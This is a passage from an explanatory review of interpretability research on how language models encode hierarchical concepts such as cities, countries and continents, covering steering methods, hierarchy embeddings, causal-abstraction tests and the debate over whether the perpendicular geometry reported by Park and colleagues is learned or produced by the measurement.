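In the example, the Europe vector is also the average of the France and Germany vectors, so a model that stored only countries would still contain it. This makes the right angles that Park and colleagues measured in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B harder to interpret. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

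### When probabilities change but readings don't

Under the theory, a sibling edit never changes the parent's reading, but it can change the parent's probability. Suppose the next word has a 10% chance of being a bird, a 10% chance of being a fish and an 80% chance of being something else. A step from bird to fish might multiply the weight of every fish token by 4 and divide the weight of every bird token by 4. The weights are then 2.5 for birds, 40 for fish and 80 for everything else, so the probability of an animal rises from 20% to about 35%, even though the activation's animal reading is unchanged. The definition allows this because it protects only narrower and separable concepts, and "animal" is broader than the choice between bird and fish.

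Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) studied side effects of this kind in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. After "He is my", an edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". But adding a vector to the activation can make "friend" more likely during the edit. They argue that the usual method treats the space as flat, with equal distances counting the same everywhere, even though steps of the same length can change the probabilities by very different amounts.

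Their alternative, dual steering, starts from the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors. It adds the concept's vector to this average, then finds the activation that would produce the new average. They prove that this changes other concepts as little as possible for a given change in the target concept, provided that the probabilities split into one factor for the target concept and another for everything else. In Gemma-3-4B, dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas the usual method shifted a substantial amount to unrelated words such as "to".

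This split requires pairs of words like "father" and "mother", which differ only in the target concept. "France" has no such pair, because no word names the same country on another continent. Dual steering may reduce accidental side effects, but the proof doesn't provide a way to change only a country's continent.

### Geometries trained to hold hierarchies

In the theory, a language model might acquire the geometry by learning to predict text. Other researchers have trained vectors specifically to represent hierarchies, using lists of pairs such as "a dog is a mammal".

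Order embeddings give each concept a list of non-negative numbers. One concept falls under another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the other's corresponding number. France (2, 0, 1, 0) therefore falls under Europe (2, 0, 0, 0) but not under Asia (0, 2, 0, 0). Germany's −1 is not allowed, so Germany would need a separate fifth entry. As in the layered view, a child has everything its parent has and something more, but order embeddings compare entries rather than angles.

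Nickel and Kiela introduced hyperbolic embeddings in 2017 to represent hierarchies in a curved space. If every concept in a tree has three children, there are 3 concepts one level down, 9 at the next level and 59,049 at the tenth. In flat space of a fixed dimension, volume grows too slowly with distance to keep so many concepts well apart. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially, as the number of concepts does, so broad concepts can sit near the centre and narrow ones near the edge. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) compares hyperbolic embeddings with its own method on the mammal branch of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. It reports that five-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings gave the correct broader concepts an average rank of 1.26, where 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language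 models.

Anabalón and colleagues placed concepts in the spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. One concept falls under another if it is later in time by more than the distance between them in space. Suppose Europe is at position 0 and time 0, France at position 1 and time 2, and Germany at position −1 and time 2. France and Germany are each 1 unit away from Europe and 2 units later, so both fall under Europe. France and Germany are 2 units apart and at the same time, so neither falls under the other.

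Anabalón and colleagues' algorithm gives each concept a random position in space, then delays the narrower concept in each pair until it is late enough. It then repairs any concept whose nearest predecessor isn't its parent. They chose a single chain of broader concepts for each of 82,115 WordNet nouns, and the algorithm reproduced the resulting hierarchy without error. It also reproduced the mammal branch, including one concept with two parents.

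These results show that a few dimensions can hold a large hierarchy, but not that a language model arranges its concepts this way. The algorithm received the hierarchy as input and was tested on whether the same hierarchy could be read back. Order and spacetime embeddings still match the layered view of edits, because in both the parent defines a region that contains all its children. A sibling edit therefore stays inside that region, while a cross-branch edit leaves it.

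### Concepts with several parents

Many concepts don't fit into a simple tree. Turkey, for example, is in both Europe and Asia. Anabalón and colleagues found that only 2,213 WordNet nouns have more than one parent, but about 26% of all the nouns have more than one path to the top, because this includes every noun below those 2,213. Park and colleagues used one parent for each concept when they measured the difference between child and parent.

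The equations allow an attribute to have two parents. A Turkey vector made of Europe, Asia and a part of its own would satisfy them for both continents. But subtracting Europe would then leave Asia as well as the Turkish part, so the remainder would no longer be specific to Turkey. Changing Turkey to France would be a sibling edit with respect to Europe, but it would also remove Asia. Whether an edit counts as sibling or cross-branch, and therefore whether the layered view keeps isolation, would then depend on which parent is considered.

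The spacetime method handles two parents by placing them at almost the same point. The algorithm counts a second parent only if it is within a millionth of a unit of the first. That worked for the only case of two parents in the mammal branch, but it would be an odd way to represent Europe and Asia, which have few countries in common.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a form of the layered view in which several parents are normal. Xiong objects that Park and colleagues define a concept only by the words that fall under it, and leave out the attributes that those words share. In Xiong's version, each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, which together divide the space in two. After a shift that moves all the thresholds to zero, a concept with the set of attributes Y is the region where all of them hold:

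R(Y) = {v : v·d_m ≥ 0 for every attribute m in Y},

where d_m is the direction for attribute m. An eagle has all the attributes of a bird and can also hunt, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region. It can lie inside other regions too, such as one for hunting animals. The impossible vector (0, 2, 1, 0) also has a simple interpretation here. It satisfies the condition that separates France from Germany but not the condition for Europe, so it is outside the region for France.

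WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o, a language model, to choose attributes and assign them to concepts. The tests therefore depend partly on one model's choices.

### Names with several tokens and earlier layers

The theory assigns vectors to single tokens, but many names consist of several. A model may have one token for "France" but use two or more for "Burkina Faso" or "Babe Ruth", so no single token vector represents the whole name. The theory also applies only to the final layer, because whitening relies on the token vectors used there. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. This seriously limits the theory's use for editing, because researchers often change activations in earlier layers, where the model can still use the altered country to compute other attributes.

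Sakata and colleagues developed a method that avoids both limits. They take the activation at the last token of a name, such as "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is part of", and estimate how small changes in it affect the later activation for the parent, "Japan". Averaging these estimates over many examples gives a linear map from child to parent. They then approximately invert this map to find a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of cities. They estimate a separate map for each step between levels in each kind of hierarchy, such as places or organisms.

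The method produces parent directions without assuming that they are perpendicular to anything, so it could find a hierarchy that doesn't have the geometry of the 2024 theory. It doesn't address concepts with multiple parents, because every concept in Sakata and colleagues' datasets has exactly one parent.

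## The view that the dependence belongs in a rule between attributes

In both the independence and layered views, the continent has its own part in a city's representation. In the rule view, a network can represent Paris as a French city without also storing that it is European, and infer the continent from the country when needed. A faithful description of the network would then include both attributes and the rule that links them.

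Such a rule reduces the number of facts a model has to store. Storing a country and a continent for each of the 3,552 cities in *RAVEL* takes 7,104 facts, while storing a country for each city and a continent for each of the 158 countries takes 3,710. The rule also covers new cases. If a story places an invented town in Japan, a model with the rule can conclude that the town is in Asia.

### The rule as an equation

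Researchers who study causation write such rules as structural equations, which state how each variable gets its value:

country = h(city)

continent = f(country)

Here h gives a city's country, and f still maps countries to continents. Unlike equations in algebra, these run in one direction, so the continent gets its value from the country and not the reverse. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations in place. For Paris, the results are as follows.

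| Edit | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe |
| Set country to Japan | Japan | Asia |
| Set continent to Asia | France | Asia |
| Set country to Japan and continent to Asia | Japan | Asia |
| Set country to Japan and continent to Europe | Japan | Europe |

When a rule computes a city's continent from its country, changing the country from France to Japan also changes the continent to Asia, so setting the continent separately adds nothing. Setting only the continent to Asia removes the rule and leaves the city in both France and Asia. Structural equations therefore allow impossible combinations whenever someone overrides the rule.

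Deleting an equation makes sense when the link is causal. For example, a thermostat switches a heater on, and someone can cut the wire between them. It is less clear what it would mean to remove the link between being a dog and being an animal.

### Attributes that can't be set separately

According to the interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the theory, added a condition on which variables it covers, which he called independent fixability in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011; journal version 2015). A set of variables meets this condition if each can be set to any of its possible values while the others are set to any of theirs. These combinations must be possible as a matter of logic, mathematics or meaning, but the laws of nature may still rule some of them out.

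Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* illustrates the condition with an example from David Lewis. One variable records whether a person says hello, and another records whether the person says hello loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so the two variables fail the condition and neither can cause the other. A particle's position and momentum meet the condition because a particle at any position can have any momentum, even though momentum depends on how position changes over time.

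"Dog" and "animal" fail the condition in the same way as the two greetings. A country and its capital meet it, because a country can move its capital. Whether a city's country and continent meet it depends on what one holds constant. They fail if a fixed table assigns each country to a continent, as in *RAVEL*, because most combinations are then impossible. If Japan could annex Paris, which would still be in Europe, the pair would meet the condition, but the country would no longer determine the continent.

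Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, applies the original theory to variables that fail the condition, using minds and brains as the example. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on brain states, which means that a mental state can't change unless the brain state changes too. Suppose a decision and the underlying brain state both seem to cause an arm to move. To test whether the decision causes the movement, one would have to change the decision without changing any other cause of the movement, including the brain state. No one can do this, so the theory implies that the decision doesn't cause the movement. By the same reasoning, being in Europe could never cause anything that being in France also causes.

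Woodward replied that the test holds the wrong thing fixed. Baumgartner describes a pigeon from this debate that pecks only at red things, and so pecks when shown a scarlet object. One can't stop the object being red while keeping it scarlet, but it would be a mistake to conclude that redness has no effect on the pigeon. Woodward therefore revised the definition of an intervention so that changing one variable may also change others linked to it by supervenience or definition. Woodward (2022) defends this revision further in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, arguing that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its lower-level basis in a consistent way.

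Baumgartner doubts that examples based on definitions tell us much about minds. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, whereas many philosophers deny that mental states are just brain states. That doubt matters less here, because in a fixed table, being in Europe is just being in one of the countries listed under Europe.

If Woodward is right, the isolation requirement is mistaken in the same way as the pigeon test. To meet it, researchers must change Paris's continent to Asia while keeping its country the same, which is like trying to stop an object being red while keeping it scarlet. They could avoid the mistake by letting the country change too, but someone would then have to decide which Asian country Paris should be in.

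### Separating constraints from causes

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) handles such cases formally, using models that have both causal equations and separate constraints on which combinations of values are permitted. After an intervention, a state is a solution only if it satisfies the remaining equations and the constraints. The paper also adds an operation, disc(X), that removes X's causal equation without giving X a value. The constraints then determine what values X can take.

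In one of their examples, two researchers study how temperature affects heatstroke, one in Celsius (TC) and the other in Fahrenheit (TF). The combined model has two causal equations and one constraint:

- TC = U, where U stands for outside conditions and equals 35
- HS = 1 (heatstroke) if TC ≥ 40, and 0 otherwise
- constraint: TF = 1.8 · TC + 32

Without any intervention, the temperature is 35°C, or 95°F, and the patient doesn't have heatstroke. Setting TC to 40 makes TF 104 and causes heatstroke. But if one sets TF to 104, the model has no solution, because the first equation still makes TC 35, and 35°C isn't 104°F. If one disconnects TC before setting TF to 104, TC becomes 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

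The same method works for Paris. The country keeps its causal equation, country = h(city), while the link between country and continent becomes a constraint. Setting the country to Japan still makes the continent Asia. Setting the continent to Asia has no solution, because the causal equation still makes the country France. If one first disconnects the country from the city, setting the continent to Asia makes the country Japan, provided Japan is the only Asian country in the model. The constraint rules out a French city in Asia and a Japanese city in Europe, both of which ordinary structural equations allow.

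An edit that sets the continent to Asia has several solutions when there are several Asian countries to choose from. Beckers and colleagues call such interventions ambiguous, a term they take from earlier work on cholesterol. Suppose a patient has 120 units of LDL cholesterol, which harms the arteries, and 70 of HDL, which protects them, for a total of 190. Reducing LDL to 110 would lower the total to 180 and help the patient, while reducing HDL to 60 would give the same total but do harm. Setting the total to 180 therefore has no definite effect on the arteries. Similarly, setting the continent to Asia determines how a model should answer a question about the continent, but not one about the language.

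Disconnecting different variables also lets us specify what an edit should preserve. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a point on a plane, described both by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so its distance is 5, and someone changes the horizontal coordinate to 4. Keeping the vertical coordinate moves the point to (4, 4), keeping the distance moves it to (4, 3), and keeping the direction moves it to about (4, 5.33). All three edits set the horizontal coordinate to 4, so "change only the horizontal coordinate" doesn't fully describe an edit.

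The method requires someone to decide in advance which links are constraints. A network's activations can also violate those constraints. Researchers can set the activations to a combination that has no solution in the model, and the network will still produce an output, but the model does not predict what it will be.

### Testing whether a network follows the rule

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a foundation for interpretability research. To test the rule view, a researcher would

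1. write down a simple model, such as city → country → continent;
2. choose the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds the country;
3. replace that part with the same part from another city, which is an interchange intervention, and make the same replacement in the simple model;
4. check whether the network and the simple model give the same answer.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements for which the network and the simple model give the same answer (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2025). According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a score of 100% means that the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network.

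Suppose the researcher puts Tokyo's country into the activation for Paris and asks for the continent. If the network computes the continent from the country, it should answer "Asia". If it looks up the country and the continent separately for each city, it should answer "Europe". Ordinary questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the network would answer "Europe" for Paris in either case. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every ordinary input correctly but doesn't always match the proposed model of its computation after an interchange of activations.

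The score depends on which cities are used. Replacing Paris's country with Berlin's should give "Europe" whether the network derives the continent from the country or looks up each separately, so replacements within a continent can't show which model is right. If half the replacements were within a continent and half were between continents, the rule would still score 50% on a network with separate lookups. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test.

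An "Asia" answer also has other possible explanations. The replaced part might contain everything about Tokyo, including a stored continent. The layered view predicts "Asia" too. To distinguish it from the rule view, the researcher would have to replace only the continent part, at a layer before the rule runs, and check whether the rule restores "Europe".

### Linear maps from subjects to attributes

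Early evidence about how models get from one item to another came from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They studied 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, mostly in GPT-J, a small open model. For each relation, they asked whether one simple function could replace the model's computation from the subject ("Miles Davis") to the object ("trumpet"):

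o ≈ β · W · s + b.

Here s is the subject's activation at a middle layer, and o is the late activation from which the model produces the object. The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues measured these changes for eight examples of the relation and averaged them. They computed the constant vector b from the same examples and added the multiplier β because the averages underestimated the size of the changes.

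In their first test, they applied the function to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same next token as the full model. It did so for most subjects in 48% of the relations. In the second test, they ran the function backwards to calculate what change to the Miles Davis activation should make the model answer "guitar", then made that change and ran the model. For almost every relation, these edits succeeded more often than the function's predictions did, and relations that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. They scored the edits only on whether the new answer appeared, not on whether the subject's other attributes stayed the same.

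Some relations had no such function. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. The links in these examples are factual and can change, since a musician can take up another instrument and a company can replace its chief executive.

When a linear function works well, the model may be computing the object from the subject, or the subject's activation may already contain the object and the function only reads it out. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found evidence for the second explanation. In OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, the linear function matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. The researchers asked whether they could predict these differences without using the relation.

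They took a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and measured how small changes in the activation of a country or person affected the model's output. They used these measurements to rank the words that each subject's activation made likely, then checked how high the answer to the real question ranked. Across 28 relations, those whose answers ranked higher tended to have better linear functions, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical orders). The activation for France apparently carries information about "Paris" even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals. This correlation doesn't show that the linear functions rely on the same information.

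A smaller experiment supports the same explanation. Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The linear function for capitals named 12 of the capitals correctly. When they replaced its matrix W, the part that depends on the country, with the matrix from the function for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. The constant part alone named none. W therefore doesn't seem to hold a rule specific to capitals. More likely, the country's activation supplies several facts and the constant part selects the kind of answer. But the model could have used a rule at an earlier layer to add the capital to that activation, and these tests wouldn't detect it.

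The linear function for the relation between landmarks and continents did about 24 percentage points better than the neutral prompt predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers, with an average of 189 landmarks for each continent in the data. A function can do well by choosing among a few continents even if it extracts little information about the continent from the landmark's activation. The link from a landmark to its continent is also factual, and the test didn't examine whether the model used the landmark's country as an intermediate step.

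### Puzzles that need an unstated country

Stronger evidence for a rule comes from questions that take two steps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested the open model Gemma-2-27B on lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which should continue with "Ottawa". The model has to infer that each city is paired with its country's capital. It could learn a direct link from Oshawa to Ottawa, or first identify Canada and then find its capital. The lists covered more than 40 countries, and the model was highly accurate when given 20 examples.

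To see whether the model identifies the country, the researchers copied activations from one kind of puzzle into another. One list might pair cities with capitals and end with "Florence", so that the answer is "Rome". Another might pair cities with telephone codes and end with "Oshawa". The researchers inserted the output of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) from the telephone puzzle into the capital puzzle. The model then gave substantial probability to "Ottawa", which was the answer to neither puzzle. The heads must have carried something closer to "Canada" than to a finished answer, and later parts of the model turned it into a capital.

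In one set of tests, the researchers copied from puzzles that paired universities with telephone codes into puzzles that paired cities with capitals. The capital of the university puzzle's country rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands to the top ten at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time. Since it often failed to reach first place, the model probably doesn't rely on these two heads alone to find the answer. The effect was much weaker with only two examples in the list. Gemma-2-2B, a smaller version of the model, was less accurate and had a weaker and noisier form of the mechanism.

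In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar chain in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

Every link in these chains is a fact that could be different. Oshawa could have been in another country, and Canada or Texas could move its capital. The layered view doesn't cover such links, because Canada isn't a kind of Ottawa. The chains therefore show that models can use rules where the parent–child geometry doesn't apply, but not that models also use rules where one concept entails another. A model could store "animal" as part of "dog" and still compute capitals from countries.

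The evidence is weaker for country and continent. When Wei and colleagues reversed a country direction in the small Qwen model, the continent the model favoured changed on only a minority of questions. Those changes suggest that the model sometimes uses the country to work out the continent. On the other questions, it may have relied on continent information stored elsewhere in the activation, or on country information that the direction didn't capture.

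## Is the layered geometry learned, or produced by the measurement?

In the layered view, a parent's vector is perpendicular to the vectors that distinguish its children. Park and colleagues found this pattern across hundreds of concepts in two small open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Other researchers then found much the same pattern in nonsense categories and random numbers. If any set of categories produces the pattern, it can't show how a model represents the link between a country and its continent.

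### Measuring 957 concepts

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet. A concept's word list contains every word below it in the hierarchy, so "dog" is on the lists for both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. That left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

To estimate a concept's vector, they started from the whitened token vectors of the words on its list. Because the theory gives all these words the same high reading, Park and colleagues looked for a direction along which they were far from zero on average but differed little from one another:

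u = S⁻¹m / |S⁻¹m|

ℓ = (u·m) u

Here m is the average of the listed words' vectors, S describes how those vectors vary around m, and u is a direction of length 1. The second formula sets the concept vector's length to the average reading along u. Using m would be a simpler estimate, and it points in a similar direction, but it gave more scattered readings.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the concept vectors worked for new words. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and measured the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The readings were close to 1 for the held-out members of most concepts and close to 0 for random words. When they shuffled the vocabulary, so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out readings fell to about 0.

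Their main test measured the cosine between the parent vector and the step from parent to child, which is 0 when the two are perpendicular. For real parents and children in Gemma, the cosines stayed close to 0 across the hierarchy, and LLaMA-3 gave similar results. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were no longer close to 0.

Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector of length 1 that changes one parent into another affects the next-word odds. The table gives the average change in log odds between pairs of words, with the standard deviation across pairs.

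| Vector added | Change between the two parents | Children compared | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal and food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete and player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word against a plant word typically rise about 170-fold. The odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly change on average, but the odds for individual pairs can easily rise or fall by a factor of three (the standard deviation is 1.22).

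Park and colleagues call this an intervention, but at the final layer the change in log odds follows from the token vectors alone, so it can be calculated without running the model on any text. The table is another measurement of the geometry and can't show whether the rest of the network depends on that geometry.

### The same shapes in nonsense

In 2024, Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues challenged these findings by running Park and colleagues' published code on categories where the theory does not predict the pattern. They later presented this work as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

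One set of categories contained emotion words. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the critics expected words for joy to have negative readings on the sadness vector, but the readings were scattered around zero and the plot looked much like the one for animals. Another set had five nonsense categories, each with roughly 100 unrelated objects. These also appeared perpendicular in the plots, and their vectors formed polytopes like those for mammals, birds and fish. When the critics replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones from an untrained model, the animal categories still produced the same shapes.

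The polytopes are the easiest part of the geometry to explain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. So a triangle for mammal, bird and fish is no evidence that the model represents them as a category. The theory also makes the narrower prediction that the words of each category gather at the corners, but in Gemma they did so only loosely.

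### Why random vectors look perpendicular

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors are usually almost perpendicular. Their inner product is a sum of many small terms, about half positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

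Trained token vectors aren't random, but whitening brings them closer to being perpendicular to one another, as random vectors with many dimensions tend to be. Suppose a vocabulary consists of (10, 1), (10, −1) and their negatives. Whitening shrinks the first entry until both entries vary equally, which makes the first two vectors perpendicular, though they were nearly parallel before. The same happens on a larger scale in Gemma. If all the whitened vectors had the same length, the typical size of the cosine between two tokens would be 1/√2048, or 0.022, whatever the words meant.

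The critics use an invented vocabulary to show how far this goes. It has six tokens, the letters a to f, and at least six dimensions, so whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. Now call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). These categories are arbitrary, and no model learned them. If each token vector has length 1, the concept vectors are

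ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ_rube = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ_lant = a, ℓ_nant = b.

The equations of the layered view then hold exactly:

- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube) · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The critics wrote the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. With the sum, the first equation gives 1 − 3 = −2. The equation holds only with the average, which the theory's rule for lengths also requires. This correction doesn't weaken their argument, because the equations would still hold if one divided the six letters in any other way.

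Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair of token vectors perpendicular. The critics argue that the equations should still hold approximately, with errors about the size found between random vectors.

### Why overlapping word lists matter

Near-perpendicular vectors alone wouldn't pass Park and colleagues' main test. Suppose the child and parent vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long. The step from parent to child is the child vector minus the parent vector, so it points partly away from the parent vector. The cosine between the two is −1/√2, or about −0.71. This is why the cosines were far from 0 when Park and colleagues replaced each real parent with a randomly chosen concept.

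The blegg example passes because the child's words are also on the parent's list. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a nonsense child, {dog, sandwich, running}, and a parent that contains the same three words plus {France, scientist, diamond}. If the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept vector is the average of its words, then the inner product of child and parent is 1/6, as is the inner product of the parent with itself. Their difference is 0, so the vector from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. In their shuffled vocabulary, the cosines were close to 0 when they estimated the vectors from complete word lists.

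The same overlap affects the table of log odds, because Park and colleagues also estimated those vectors from complete lists. Suppose two parent categories each contain 100 random words with whitened vectors of average length, and the concept vectors are simple averages. Adding the step from one parent to the other would change the log odds between the parents by about 6.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the log odds between two children by 0 on average. Those figures are close to the plant and animal row. Smaller categories give larger effects, but with the minimum of 50 words the change would be only about 9, so the 14.42 for scientists and contestants is harder to explain this way.

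### What remains after splitting the words

Kiho Park, the lead author of the original work, replied that the critics' emotion plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy, so it couldn't show that sadness was perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy. With a vector for each emotion, the cosine between sadness and that difference was 0.68, far from perpendicular. The cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. The layered view predicts a positive cosine here because joy and sadness should share a component for emotion, whereas the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

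Park and colleagues responded mainly with a new control that breaks the overlap between word lists. For each concept separately, they drew a random 70% of the words and estimated the vector from those. A word in the child's sample was therefore missing from the parent's sample 30% of the time. The cosines moved away from 0 to around −0.2 in the shuffled vocabulary, but stayed close to 0 with Gemma's real vectors.

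The shift in the shuffled vocabulary is about what one would expect. If a child has half of its parent's words and the concept vectors are averages of random vectors, the expected cosine is

−0.3 / √(2 − 0.4) ≈ −0.24.

For a child with a quarter of its parent's words, it is about −0.16. Real vectors don't show this shift because words with related meanings have related vectors. Even if "dog" is missing from the animal sample, "cat" and "horse" give the vector much the same direction.

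The control of shuffling the vocabulary is evidence against the claim that the result comes entirely from high dimensions and overlapping lists. Shuffling also destroys the successful readings for held-out words, which supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues also found that sibling concepts had similar vectors in Gemma but nearly perpendicular ones in the shuffled vocabulary. Training has therefore given the words of a category something in common that a linear reading can detect, at least at the output of these two models.

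It is less clear that the right angles are learned. A parent's vector is close to the average of its children's vectors, weighted by how many words each child has, so deviations from a right angle tend to cancel across the children. For example, two equally large children might have vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1), with a parent at their average, (2, 0). The steps from the parent to the children are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their cosines with the parent are 0.71 and −0.71, which average to 0 although neither step is perpendicular to the parent. The relevant evidence is therefore the small cosines for individual concepts, which were found in Gemma. They mean that a parent's children all have about the same projection onto its vector.

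Shuffling also removes every relation between words, including ordinary similarity of meaning. The control can therefore show that the geometry depends on meaning, but not that the model represents hierarchy specifically, since a simpler relation between words might be enough to produce the pattern.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose such an explanation. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism". They measure this with the score

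M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1),

where R is how often two words occur together divided by how often they would by chance. If two words occur together three times as often as chance predicts, M is 1. If they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, M is 0, and the maximum is 2.

In the English Wikipedia, the average score fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve

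f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d),

where d is the number of steps. Each extra step reduces the average score by about 71%.

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learns from these co-occurrences. The eigenvectors of the table of scores approximately determine its vectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights across the words that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector becomes an axis of the word vectors, and the words are more spread out along axes with larger eigenvalues.

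A small example uses the words flower, tree, bird and fish. Flower and tree are plants, and bird and fish are animals. Two different words in the same group are two steps apart, and a plant and an animal are four steps apart. The fitted curve gives a score of 1.967 for each word with itself, 0.166 for two different words in the same group, and 0.014 for a plant with an animal. The resulting table of scores has four eigenvectors.

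| Axis | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.11 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 |

For the axis that separates plants from animals, for instance, the calculation for "flower" is 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 ≈ 2.11. After the common axis, the broad division between plants and animals has the largest eigenvalue, and the finer divisions follow. Siblings have higher scores than words from different branches, which produces this order without anyone specifying plants and animals as categories.

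The four-word case simplifies by leaving out the broader words. Including "organism", "plant" and "animal" changes the four largest eigenvalues to 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 and 1.80. The order is the same, but the broad division stands out much more, because "plant" often occurs with "flower" and "tree". Nava and Wyart prove that the main divisions run from broad to fine in any complete tree where every word above the bottom level has the same number of children, provided the score is positive and falls with distance. WordNet is much less regular, so the result applies to it only approximately.

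The right angles of the layered view appear here too. If the animal vector is the average of the bird and fish vectors, its inner product with the step from bird to fish is half the difference between the squared lengths of the fish and bird vectors. Both squared lengths are 1.967, so the inner product is 0.

### Testing the co-occurrence theory

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 11,735 nouns that have one clear place in WordNet and are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions from Wikipedia and took Gemma-2B's token vectors for comparison. They sampled WordNet for 15-word trees in which every word above the bottom level had two children, using up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. For each tree, they measured how closely the main axes of the real vectors matched the axes the fitted curve predicts.

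Both sets of vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled ones did. They also matched better than the same 15 vectors did when the researchers moved them to different positions in the tree, so the match depended on which word was the parent of which. Gemma's vectors still matched when the researchers subtracted the average without whitening, so the critics' objection to whitening doesn't apply to this result.

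They then repeated Park and colleagues' main test, including the separate 70% samples, on vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again close to perpendicular to the parent, though with more scatter than in Gemma. Vectors that don't come from a language model can therefore pass even the version of the test that withstood the critics' objections.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but "is not driven by" its function. Their results support a weaker claim, that the geometry need not serve a function. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but Gemma learns from much more than pairs of nearby words, so the pattern could have other causes there. The vectors that passed Park and colleagues' test also had the hierarchy built in, because the researchers calculated them from distances in WordNet. The researchers ran only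 the test of the main axes on the vectors made from actual Wikipedia counts, which are noisy.

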